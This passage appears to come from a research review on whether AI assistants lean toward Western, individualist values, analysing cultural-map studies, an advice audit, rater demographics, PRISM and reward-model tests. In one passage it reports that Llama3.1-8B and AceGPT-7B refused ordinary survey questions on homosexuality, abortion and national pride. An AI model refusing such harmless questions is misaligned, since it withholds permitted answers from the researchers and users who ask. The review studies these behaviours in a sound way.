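The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases (42%) where it could be calculated. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, though its answers varied by only about a point on the ten-point scale. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative shifted Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries.

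The Western lean survived all this in one respect only. These are the positions of the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, under neutral instructions:

| Model | Developed in | Self-expression (+) or survival (−) | Secular (+) or traditional (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
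| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

All ten lie on the self-expression side, but they are scattered on the secular-traditional axis, with four on the traditional side. Khan and colleagues note the same split in Tao and colleagues' results, where the GPT models consistently leaned toward self-expression but varied a good deal between secular and traditional values. The lean toward self-expression is therefore much better established than any resemblance to a particular country.

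The 42% figure is also less damaging to the group result than it looks, because the denominator of Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio is the difference between models. The ratio tests whether researchers can tell the models apart, and the table shows that they often can't. If every model gave homosexuality a 9 or a 10 and most countries averaged 4, the models would barely differ, and even slight noise would push the ratio above 1. Researchers could then say little about which model was more tolerant, but they could be quite sure that all of them were more tolerant than most countries.

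Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion under every wording, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one about national pride, so neither can be placed on the map. Safety training makes models less likely to answer the questions that best separate cultures. If developers train more models this way, the surveys will increasingly describe only the models that answer these questions.

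### Whether the training text explains the lean

Atari and colleagues thought the lean most likely came from training data written by people in WEIRD populations, which they summed up as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". Tao and colleagues also pointed to the training data. Nguyen and Ahmad object that, if this were right, models built for other populations should move toward those populations. The three Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba trained heavily on Chinese text, all fall on the self-expression side. AceGPT-7B, which had further training on Arabic text, has no position because one of its answers is missing. When the researchers filled in that answer with the midpoint of the scale, as an illustration, the model landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country close by. They conclude that the Western result reflects the training data less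 than the instrument, a ten-question probe in English that reduces the answers to two axes.

This counts against a simple version of the training-data explanation, but the test is weak. AceGPT's Arabic training was added to an existing model, so it shows only that adding Arabic text late did not produce an Arab profile, and the model could not be placed on the map anyway because it refused one question. The Qwen models answered in English. A model trained on both Chinese and English text might well draw on the English text when asked in English, as the training-data explanation would predict. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that asking in Chinese or Arabic could change the results. Vicario and colleagues' results suggest it might not change them much, but they tested an American model.

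The best evidence that training text matters comes from Talkie, which was trained only on text from before 1931 and was the one model in *The Economist*'s test that fell outside the self-expression half. According to the article, as quoted by Why Evolution Is True, the model treats God as extremely important and is "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". Il Post adds that it was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America or Africa, which is plausible for a model trained on old books in English.

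Qi and colleagues scored each country separately on the five traits in WEIRD, although Gervais and Henrich had warned that the acronym was never a theory. In an analysis of all five together, only two predicted how well GPT-3.5 Instruct matched a country. Rich was the stronger predictor, and Western was barely statistically significant. The model matched Russia and some East Asian countries relatively well. The researchers then tested whether countries' weight in the training text could explain the pattern, using internet statistics as a proxy. The share of people online did not explain it. A rating of internet freedom, which covers access, censorship and users' rights, explained part of the effect, but less than half.

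They suggest that human feedback may account for some of the rest. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their questionnaire about the goodness and safety of the world to two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the pretrained model and the one Meta had trained further, partly with a reward model built on human preferences. The pretrained version scored within the human range on three of the four scales and just below it on the fourth. The further-trained version scored lower on those three, in line with the other assistants. This is only one pair of models, and the beliefs tested have little to do with family or individualism. Still, the comparison shows that later training can move a model's answers away from the human average, so web text cannot be the only influence on an assistant's answers.

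### Close to the West, and like nobody

Boelaert and colleagues reject the idea that models lean toward any population. *Population Fidelity* (2026) summarizes their view as "machine bias", meaning that models misrepresent human groups and that which groups they favour varies arbitrarily between models and topics. Qi and colleagues cite them as arguing that models have their own response patterns, which match no group.

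Part of this is compatible with everything above. If Swedes average 8 on a question and the model answers 10, Sweden can be the nearest country even though the model matches no population. Atari and colleagues found an outlier whose nearest neighbours were WEIRD populations, *The Economist* found models beyond Sweden, and gpt-4o-mini's answers condemn fare-dodging more strongly than those of most publics.

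Models also fail to reproduce the disagreement among people within a country. *Population Fidelity* cites research in which models came close to a population's average answers but missed much of the variation around them. An assistant that always gave the average American answer would represent Americans poorly, because a large minority of them hold the opposite view on many of these questions.

The claim that the errors are arbitrary is harder to accept. Arbitrary errors would put some models on the survival side of the map, but GPT-3 and its successors, ten models from three countries, and all the modern models in *The Economist*'s test lean toward self-expression. These results aren't fully independent, since they rest on much the same questions, usually in English. On religion and national pride, the models do scatter, and there "machine bias" looks like a fair description. The evidence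 therefore supports only a narrow finding that, on questions about tolerance and personal morality, models answer more like the publics of rich Western countries than like those of most other places, and sometimes go further in that direction than any public does.

None of the ten map questions is about what a grown daughter owes her parents. A model with Western answers about abortion may not have Western answers about family duty, since Khan and colleagues found that a model's resemblance to a culture on some dimensions was a poor guide to its resemblance on others. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that even among countries, cultural distance from the United States is only a rough guide to individualism. To learn how an assistant would answer the woman with the job offer, researchers have to ask it for advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) did so with three models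 and found that the advice leaned toward individualism on average but in the opposite direction for Japan.

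## Individualism in the advice that assistants give

Users are more likely to describe their situation and ask what to do than to ask an assistant how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. Testing a model's advice is therefore a more direct way to measure what users will encounter than giving it a survey, and it gives the model less of a cue that someone is studying its values. The two tests can produce different results. For example, a model could agree in a survey that grown children owe their parents care and still advise the woman with the job offer to accept it.

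Advice is harder to measure, though. Somebody has to decide how individualist a page of text is, and then what to compare it with.

### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, attempted this in an April 2026 preprint, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* The audit consists of ten first-person dilemmas, each ending "What should I do?" One writer hates the degree their parents borrowed money to pay for. Another has just married, and her husband expects her to give up her career. Others face an arranged match, an unhappy marriage, or a manager's bad decision that nobody dares to question. One dilemma closely resembles the example of the job abroad. An eldest child has an offer in another country, but their ageing parents are visibly struggling, though they insist they will be fine.

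Jeripity Venkata put these dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For nine countries, each model got every dilemma in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, each model got the dilemmas only in English, without such a sentence. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores.

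The audit then subtracted a survey value meant to show where people in that country stand. Each dilemma is matched to one World Values Survey question, and the value is the country's average answer, rescaled to run from 1 to 5. Suppose the judges give a reply to an Indian eldest child a 4 and a 3, which average 3.5. India's value for this dilemma is 2.56, so the gap is +0.94, which counts as too individualist. The same reply would have a gap of +1.89 for a Nigerian, because Nigeria's value is 1.61, and −1.50 for a German, because Germany's is 5.00.

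The average gap over all 840 answers was +0.76, with +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Nigeria had a gap of +1.85 and India +0.82, while Japan was the only country with a negative gap (−0.43). By topic, the gap was largest for the new wife's career (+1.85) and the arranged marriage (about +1.8), and slightly negative for the dilemma about the manager (−0.26). The audit's main significance test exaggerates the certainty because it treats the 840 answers as independent, although they answer the same ten questions. A second analysis that allowed for this still put the average well above zero.

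### The survey questions behind the gaps

The audit's main weakness is its survey values. It identifies its five survey questions by number and describes them as covering authority, gender roles, divorce, obedience and religion. Only the religion description matches the official topics for those questions, which are listed in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue entry for the Japanese data.

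| Number | Topic according to the audit | Official topic |
|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion in life |

The wrong numbers could be a slip in the write-up, but the values in the audit's table fit the official topics. Its "divorce" values are 5.00 for Japan, 1.00 for Nigeria and 2.35 for Germany, which is well below South Korea. This ranking would be strange for attitudes to divorce but makes sense for respect for authority. In IHSN's counts for Japan, 80.6% of respondents called more respect for authority a bad thing, while in the Nigerian entry of IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), 90.6% called it a good thing.

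The 2.56 used as the benchmark for advice to an Indian eldest child apparently measures what Indians think of women as executives. The World Values Survey's questionnaire includes a far more relevant statement, "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents". It also has direct questions about divorce and about obedience in children. Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o independently match the ten dilemmas to the five questions, and it agreed with the audit on seven. But GPT-4o probably worked from the audit's descriptions of the questions, in which case it could not have noticed that the numbers belonged to other questions.

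The rescaling also looks wrong. Jeripity Venkata describes a formula under which a country scores 5.00 only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. With the counts above, that formula gives Japan about 4.59 and Nigeria about 1.20. The audit probably set the lowest and highest countries in the survey to 1 and 5 instead. If so, a survey value shows where a country stands among other countries, whereas a judge's 3 means that the advice is balanced. Subtracting one from the other would then not show whether the advice matches local opinion.

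The figures below are averages of the audit's published scores and survey values for each country. They match the gaps the audit reports to within 0.02. The gaps are calculated from unrounded averages.

| Country | Average score of the advice | Average survey value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
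| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but India comes fifth, and Indian users got the least individualist advice of all. More importantly, the United States has a gap of +0.65, not far below the overall average. If the gap measured a Western lean, Americans should have had little or none. Much of the gap probably comes from a mismatch between two different scales that both run from 1 to 5.

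The Japan result looks even weaker. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated picture of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan. Yet the advice to Japanese users scored about the same as the advice to Mexican and Chinese users. The gap is negative because Japan has the highest survey value of the ten countries, which includes a 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, two through respect for authority and two through religion. No answer can score above 5, so the gap on those four could only be zero or negative. Jeripity Venkata checked the result by dropping the three marriage and gender dilemmas and found a slightly wider gap of −0.48, but kept the two religion dilemmas. China's value on religion is 4.99, which shows that the scale counts a country's lack of religion as individualism.

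### What the scores show without the survey

The judges' scores don't depend on the survey, and they lean toward individualism. The average was above the midpoint of 3 for every country, though only barely for India. Adding the survey values back to the published gaps gives average scores of about 4.3 for the advice on the new wife's career, 4.2 on the arranged marriage and 3.1 on the manager. The advice was therefore still more individualist about family than about work. The claim that assistants are more deferential at work than people in these countries isn't supported, because it relies on confidence in governments.

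The judges' scores may be unreliable. They correlated at 0.575, so either judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. No human checked a sample, and Jeripity Venkata accepts that the judges may share the lean of the models they were scoring. The judges also gave each answer a separate score for family, but their instructions defined the ends of the scale only once, as collectivist and individualist, so it is unclear whether the average of 2.77 means that the advice favoured family or neglected it.

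The wording of the dilemmas also matters, because most of the writers have already decided what they want and their families oppose it. The new wife writes that she does not want to give up her career, and the student writes of hating the degree "deeply". An assistant that backs them may be individualist, or it may just be responding to the preferences they stated. None of the ten writers shares the family's wishes and asks how to persuade a reluctant spouse. The eldest child with the offer abroad comes closest to being undecided, and a larger set of dilemmas like that one would be a better test.

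Even with perfect survey data, a country's average would be a poor guide to what the person asking wants. Suppose most Nigerians think an unhappy couple should stay together. A Nigerian who asks an assistant about leaving her partner may well be in the minority, and advice based on the majority view could fail her. Jeripity Venkata makes a similar point, claiming only to show how models behave, not what users in these countries want. Whether advice should follow local values at all is also disputed, and is discussed later with the remedies.

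### Naming a country and changing the language

The same data show how the models react to learning where someone is from, most clearly for Nigeria. The audit used English for Nigeria, so the Nigerian prompt that named no country was identical to the American one. The advice scored 4.17 on that prompt, against 4.23 for the United States. When the writer added "I am from Nigeria", the score fell to 3.77. The audit ran this version twice, because naming the country in the local language and naming it in English produced the same prompt for Nigeria, and the other run scored 3.78. The drop is therefore much larger than the noise between runs, at least in this one pair.

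In Spanish, adding "I am from Mexico" lowered the individualism score from 4.05 to 3.52. In Japanese, the equivalent sentence lowered it from 3.90 to 3.63, so the models gave less individualist advice to users who said they were from Japan, whether or not that reflects a stereotype. German and Brazilian users got slightly more individualist advice after naming their country.

Language mattered less. When prompts in both languages named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, but this difference was not statistically significant. Jeripity Venkata treats these as three distinct mechanisms, but the difference between Gemini and GPT-5.4 is too small to support that. The translations came from Google Translate, which may have changed the tone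 of a sentence about family duty.

### Values in real conversations

The dilemmas were invented, and each model answered in a single turn. Anthropic, by contrast, can see what people actually ask. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) started with 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgment than on facts. Claude then labelled the values expressed in its own responses. A value was any consideration about what is good or right that shaped the response. If a user complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked.

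The most common values were about doing a job well: helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Autonomy was not among the top ten. Jeripity Venkata cites the study as showing that Claude emphasises personal autonomy and individual enablement in about 35% of exchanges, but no single value appeared nearly that often, so the figure could only come from adding many together. The overall ranking is also a poor guide to personal advice, because the sample covers every kind of request that called for judgment.

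When people asked for relationship advice, Claude brought up "healthy boundaries" far more often than it did overall. This idea treats a relationship as something between separate people who each need protection from the other's demands. That is some evidence of an individualist habit, but it is weak because many of those users may have been describing controlling partners. "Filial piety" also appeared, but among the rare values, three quarters of which occurred in fewer than 0.04% of conversations.

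Huang and colleagues also found that Claude often responded with the same values users expressed, such as "authenticity". In advice on relationships and personal wellbeing, though, it typically acknowledged the user's concern and then suggested another way to look at it. An assistant's own leanings would have most room to show in this kind of reframing. They broke down their results by task, users' values and type of response, but not by country, so their results cannot show whether Claude reframes a daughter's worries the same way in Lagos and in Boston.

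### Chinese and English prompts

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found a much larger effect of language than the audit did. They gave OpenAI's GPT tests from cultural psychology in English and Chinese. Some measure social orientation, meaning whether people see themselves as independent or as bound up with others. The rest measure cognitive style, for example whether people explain someone's behaviour by character or by circumstances. GPT's answers were more interdependent and more attentive to context in Chinese than in English, as were those of ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. When asked in Chinese, GPT was also more likely to recommend advertisements that appealed to connections with others. Telling it to answer as a Chinese person shifted its answers too.

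Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to replicate this and mostly failed. They object that the original tasks had only 4 to 12 questions each and that the researchers had not released the questions, so they wrote 30 to 60 new ones for each of four main experiments. They gave these to eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. Language made no overall difference in any experiment, though a few models showed an effect on one task each, and GPT showed one on two tasks.

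Their null result is less decisive than it looks. For the task about explaining behaviour, they instructed the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which would probably hide much of any effect of language. They also asked for a reason with every answer, which the original study had not done. Because they had to write their own questions, they can't tell whether the original effect never existed or depended on the original wording. Together, the two papers support at most the claim that some models, on some tasks, answer more interdependently in Chinese. Sun and Wang sent their objections to the journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, which declined to publish them, saying they did not fundamentally challenge the study's conclusions.

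The two sides also disagree about whether a model's country of origin matters. In a short workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report that Western models consistently put "Autonomy" first and Chinese models favour "Harmony". Sun and Wang found no overall difference between models from the two countries.

None of these studies asked for help with a family decision, but the audit did so in both languages. With no country named, the advice scored 4.23 in English and 3.95 in Chinese, a drop in the direction that Lu and colleagues would predict. Adding "I am from China" lowered the score further, to 3.50, whether the rest of the message was in Chinese or in English. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit yet. Jeripity Venkata has published all 840 answers, so anyone could rescore them against the survey's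 questions on divorce and the care of parents without querying the models again.

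## Who supplies the text, the ratings and the rules

If assistants do lean toward individualist advice, the lean could have come from the web text, the example answers, the pairwise judgments and the instructions raters followed, or the written principles. Knowing who supplied each of these doesn't show which of them caused the lean, and for several of them nobody seems to have run the experiment needed to find out.

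### The text

Atari and colleagues use the phrase "WEIRD in, WEIRD out" to attribute WEIRD outputs to the pretraining text. Testing this idea requires knowing where the text came from, which outsiders may have to estimate, as Qi and colleagues did from internet statistics. Language is only a rough guide to origin. An English page about leaving one's parents may come from Lagos, Manila or Dallas, and a Hindi one may be a translation of an American self-help book.

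The experimental evidence is limited. Talkie's pre-1931 training text differed from a modern corpus in almost every way, not only in who wrote it. Models trained on a lot of Chinese or Arabic text have not shifted as the explanation predicts.

### The raters on record

A few papers report the demographics of their raters. Ouyang and colleagues sent an optional, anonymous survey to the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, and 19 replied. The nationality percentages are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Seventeen of the 19 had a university degree, and 14 were under 35. The labelers on an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American, though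 30% were Filipino.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic got 80% to 85% of their comparisons from about 30 regular workers. Half of these workers came through Upwork, and the other half were US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 115 raters made the comparisons that Anthropic released, all of which were in English.

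These figures are at least four years old and describe a few dozen people, so they are weak evidence of who rates answers now, but they do show that the sampling claim needs care. Only four of the 18 contractors who gave OpenAI their nationality were American or Canadian. If raters' nationality determined whose values a model learns, a group like this should have made OpenAI's models less Western. Yet every GPT model that Tao and colleagues placed on the cultural map leaned toward self-expression, including those released after 2022.

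### Whose standard a rater applies

One reason may be that the contractors were applying OpenAI's idea of a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. They also scored applicants' sample answers from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6. Applicants whose idea of a good answer differed from the researchers' were presumably less likely to be hired.

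Some of the instructions guard against American assumptions by telling raters to reward answers that don't take "football" to mean the American game or "the president" to mean the American one. But parts of the rating form reflect such assumptions. It has a box for answers that denigrate a "protected class", a term from American discrimination law, and another for answers that express moral judgment, such as "A daughter should not leave her parents when they need her". The form doesn't tell raters to penalise moral judgment, but a rater could reasonably guess that a tick counted against an answer, since neighbouring boxes cover violence and harmful advice.

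A contractor in Manila may therefore have judged answers to the job-abroad question by her own values, by OpenAI's rules, or by her guess at what an American customer would like, and her nationality is not enough to tell which. At Anthropic, by contrast, Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide what "helpful" meant, and at least half of the regular workers lived in the United States. An American standard could have entered through the rules at OpenAI and through the raters' own tastes at Anthropic. To separate these influences, researchers could give the same pairs of answers to raters in Manila and in Ohio, with and without the rules. None of the studies discussed here did this.

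Two later publications show how much a developer can disclose. Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. Meta's researchers, in the work by Zhang and colleagues, reported their raters' countries, languages, and pay, which ranged from $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. But they released that dataset for research, so it doesn't show who rates answers for Meta's own products. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) still complain that model providers disclose little about how they carry out alignment.

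### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tried to widen the pool of raters and let them rate answers without being told what a good answer was. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with AI models. Two could be about anything, two were to touch on the person's values, and two were to raise something that people in their community would disagree about. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

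Kirk and colleagues describe the PRISM participants as coming from 75 countries, but that figure counts countries of birth. About 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States formed samples matched to the census, so these two countries supplied roughly 40% of the participants. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the whole sample skews White, Western and educated. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticise its coverage of poorer regions more strongly, and count participants from only one country in Africa and two in South America. Researchers still use the data, and *PRISM-X* (2026) does so to study personalised models, on the grounds that few datasets have the features this requires.

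The choice of raters changes which model ranks first. Llama 7B fell seven places when the ranking included only participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven when it included only those from Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since even random groups of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small panel choose a single model, then checked how well everyone else liked the choice. Panels of 100 American men tended to choose models that suited Americans as a whole less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 white Americans chose slightly better than representative panels for the population on average, but worse for Americans who were not white. No panel could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model among Americans would have been a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when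 compared with three random others.

These results concern a choice between finished models. The researchers did not train separate models on different groups' ratings, so the simulation supports the sampling claim but does not test the step that matters most to that claim.

### What PRISM's participants asked for

Before the conversations, the participants had written a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted these 1,500 replies using a list of about 50 values. Truthfulness came up most often, in 49% of them. Friendliness and help, usefulness, politeness, and safety each came up in 21% to 23%. People also meant different things by truth. Some wanted it backed by expert consensus, others wanted all sides presented, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought others suppressed.

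Participants rarely mentioned values connected with family and community. Two asked for something that the researchers coded as collectivism and one for respect for elders, while nobody mentioned belonging or returning favours. This does not show that the participants were individualists, because the question was about how a machine should behave. Someone who phones her mother every day may see no reason to mention family when asked for an AI's ideal personality. Individual values also had little support. Autonomy got one request and three objections, and independence in choosing goals got four requests and eight objections.

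The most common complaint, raised by about 18% of participants, is more relevant to the woman with the job offer. They objected to an AI that is biased or pushes its own position, and many of them wanted it to leave the decision to the human. This objection applies equally well to decisions made by an individual or a family, since the assistant would be intruding on either.

Differences between regions were modest, and the researchers present them only as leads for later work. For instance, Latin Americans were about 13 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to ask for truthfulness, and people from German-speaking Europe were about 21 points more likely to ask for caution. The sorting was only moderately reliable. Two people who coded the same sample had an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

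### The answers on offer

A wider pool of raters will not help much if all the answers they see are alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model hardly ever writes the religious reply, raters cannot choose it, and the model cannot learn from their ratings that some people prefer it.

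To find out how often this happens, the researchers first wrote 60 everyday requests. The polling firm YouGov showed 20 of them to each of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each request, people chose among four answers: two selected to lean in opposite directions on some value, one selected to be balanced, and the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B. In every country, people's choices spread widely around the middle of the cultural map, with a substantial share in each quarter. The researchers then gave 21 models the same requests. In English, all of the models landed almost entirely in the secular, self-expression quarter, and by the researchers' count only 41% of people's positions fell in this region. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved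 toward traditional and survival values.

The 41% may be too low, because the main analysis leaves out every case where someone picked Llama's own answer, and the people who did so are the most likely to be content with how models already write. The analysis also covers only the two axes of the map. Some of the 60 requests contrasted individual with collective values, which is closer to the question of the job abroad, but the headline results do not include them.

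The researchers then took the opening messages from PRISM and built three sets of training data that differed only in where the candidate answers came from. In the first, Llama wrote each answer independently. The second kept PRISM's original answers from 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote four answers together, after a prompt that asked for responses that "represent diverse values" without naming any. GPT-4o acted as the rater, choosing whichever answer better fitted a target, such as traditional values. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o judge whether the trained models fitted the target better than the original models did.

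Models trained on the first two sets won barely more often than chance, so even 21 different models had not supplied enough variety. Models trained on the third set won about 70% to 90% of the time. Those win rates may be inflated because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the outcome. The differences between the sets are more reliable because GPT-4o judged all three.

The third set is also evidence against a simple version of "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". On average across models, a batch of four independently written answers contained a traditional one only 15% of the time, but the prompt for diverse values raised this to 60%. The models had evidently learned to write traditional answers but seldom did so without that prompt, which could be due to the proportions of the pretraining text, later training, or both.

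Preference training may create a feedback loop, because raters usually compare responses from models that developers have already trained on earlier preferences. If those models nearly always advise the woman to follow her own wishes, new raters in Lagos or Manila can only pick the best-written version of that advice.

Zhang and colleagues used the third method to collect a dataset from human raters, called Community Alignment. Raters in the same five countries compared four answers at a time, three written to differ and one default, and explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons. The researchers compare it with the two earlier collections as follows:

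| | Anthropic's 2022 data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per request | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |

The data still covers only five countries, none of them in Africa or East Asia. But the last row matters for the job-abroad question, because ten people's judgments of the same pair show how much they disagree, whereas a single judgment is treated as everyone's.

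### Written principles and AI judges

Some developers replace human raters with a model that applies a written list of principles, or constitution. Who writes the principles then matters instead of where the raters come from. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that Anthropic's 2023 constitution reduced most of the world's perspectives to prompts about what a non-Western audience might find harmful. The only attempt they found to involve the public in writing a constitution included only US citizens. The model's biases also affect its ratings wherever a principle leaves room for interpretation.

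The Community Alignment experiment shows that a specific rule can override an AI judge's own leaning, at least when the answers on offer differ. GPT-4o leans toward self-expression on the cultural map, but it mostly complied when researchers told it to pick the more traditional or the more security-minded answer. In a check on 120 hand-labelled pairs, it chose correctly 86% of the time on the secular-traditional axis and 78% on the security versus self-expression axis. Models trained on its choices then moved toward the target values. Anthropic's published principles are much more general than "prefer the traditional answer", and none of these studies measured whose values a judge's choices reflect when the principle could support either answer.

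### Reading opinions off a reward model

Raters' choices reach the assistant through the reward model, so another approach is to examine that model directly. Because it scores answers rather than writing them, it cannot refuse or dodge a question. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven open reward models score each possible answer to survey questions. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. Yang then compared the shares with how real groups of people had answered, mainly on 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans.

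How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the groups matched best and worst were fairly similar across all seven, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to Americans from the South with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 relatively well, and some religious groups and people with strong political views relatively poorly. These results don't fit a simple account in which reward models reflect the views of educated Western raters.

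The method may partly explain the result. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the options gives each a similar share, and a nearly even spread will look most like groups whose members are divided and least like groups whose members mostly agree. Yang collected most of the data in 2024 and did not train any assistant with these reward models. Because the Pew respondents were all in the United States, the audit can't show whether the reward models resemble Americans more than they resemble Nigerians. Yang also ran the same comparison on PRISM's more international participants, and there too the choice of reward model mattered more than the group. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group had very little effect.

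Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models, five of them in depth, by checking which of two texts each model scored higher. They built the pairs from existing tests of stereotypes, safety and moral judgment, not from opinion surveys. The leading reward models tended to prefer the text that went against a stereotype when the subject was race or religion, and the stereotyped text when it was gender or profession. These tendencies nearly cancelled out in the overall average. Reward models that did better on the standard benchmark also avoided racial and religious stereotypes more, but the same was not true for gender.

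One of their tests is closer to family duty. Each item describes a situation and two possible actions, one of which breaks a social norm that the researchers deliberately left unstated. The five main reward models scored the conforming action higher 88% to 95% of the time, so reward models evidently pick up social norms without being told them. However, the test counts the dataset's own norms as correct, so it cannot show whether the models would do as well with the norms of a village in Bangladesh.

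Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that results could depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. On one set of everyday moral questions, the reward model with the highest benchmark score chose correctly 39% of the time in one format and over 99% in another. Yang's main results use a single format. A check on one survey question suggested that this made little difference, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez's later finding is a reason to treat the exact rankings of groups with caution.

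### Tested and untested links

The studies so far have tested some of the steps between a source and an assistant's answers, and left others to inference.

| Step | Closest experiment | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text to answers | Talkie's old books produced a more traditional model | That the nationality of modern writers has a similar effect |
| All later training to answers | One Llama model's view of the world grew darker after Meta's further training | Which part of the training was responsible |
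| Raters' backgrounds to the preferred model | Kirk and colleagues' panels chose among finished models | That training on each group's ratings would produce different assistants |
| Company guidelines to raters' choices | None in these studies | That raters abroad apply an American standard |
| Answers on offer to learned values | Zhang and colleagues trained models on three sets of candidates | That human raters in place of GPT-4o would give the same result |
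| Reward model's opinions to the assistant's | None in these studies | That the groups a reward model matches are the ones an assistant will resemble |

The sampling claim needs the third step most. A direct test would train two copies of one model on ratings of the same varied set of answers, using Indian raters' choices for one copy and American raters' choices for the other, and then ask both copies the woman's question. Community Alignment already contains ratings from both countries, so a version of this experiment would need no new raters.

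## Private preferences and wants defined by relationships

An experiment with Indian and American ratings would not test the structural claim, because both copies of the model would still learn from people judging alone. That claim assumes that people cannot settle some wants in private, so it needs an exact definition of such wants and evidence that people have them.

A private preference is a want that a person can settle and report without reference to what others want or expect. A relational want is one whose content or strength depends on what particular other people wish or expect, or on the person's role toward them. Either kind can benefit oneself or others. A man who decides on his own to give a kidney to a stranger has a private preference, while a man who wants a sports car only because his brother admires them has a relational want.

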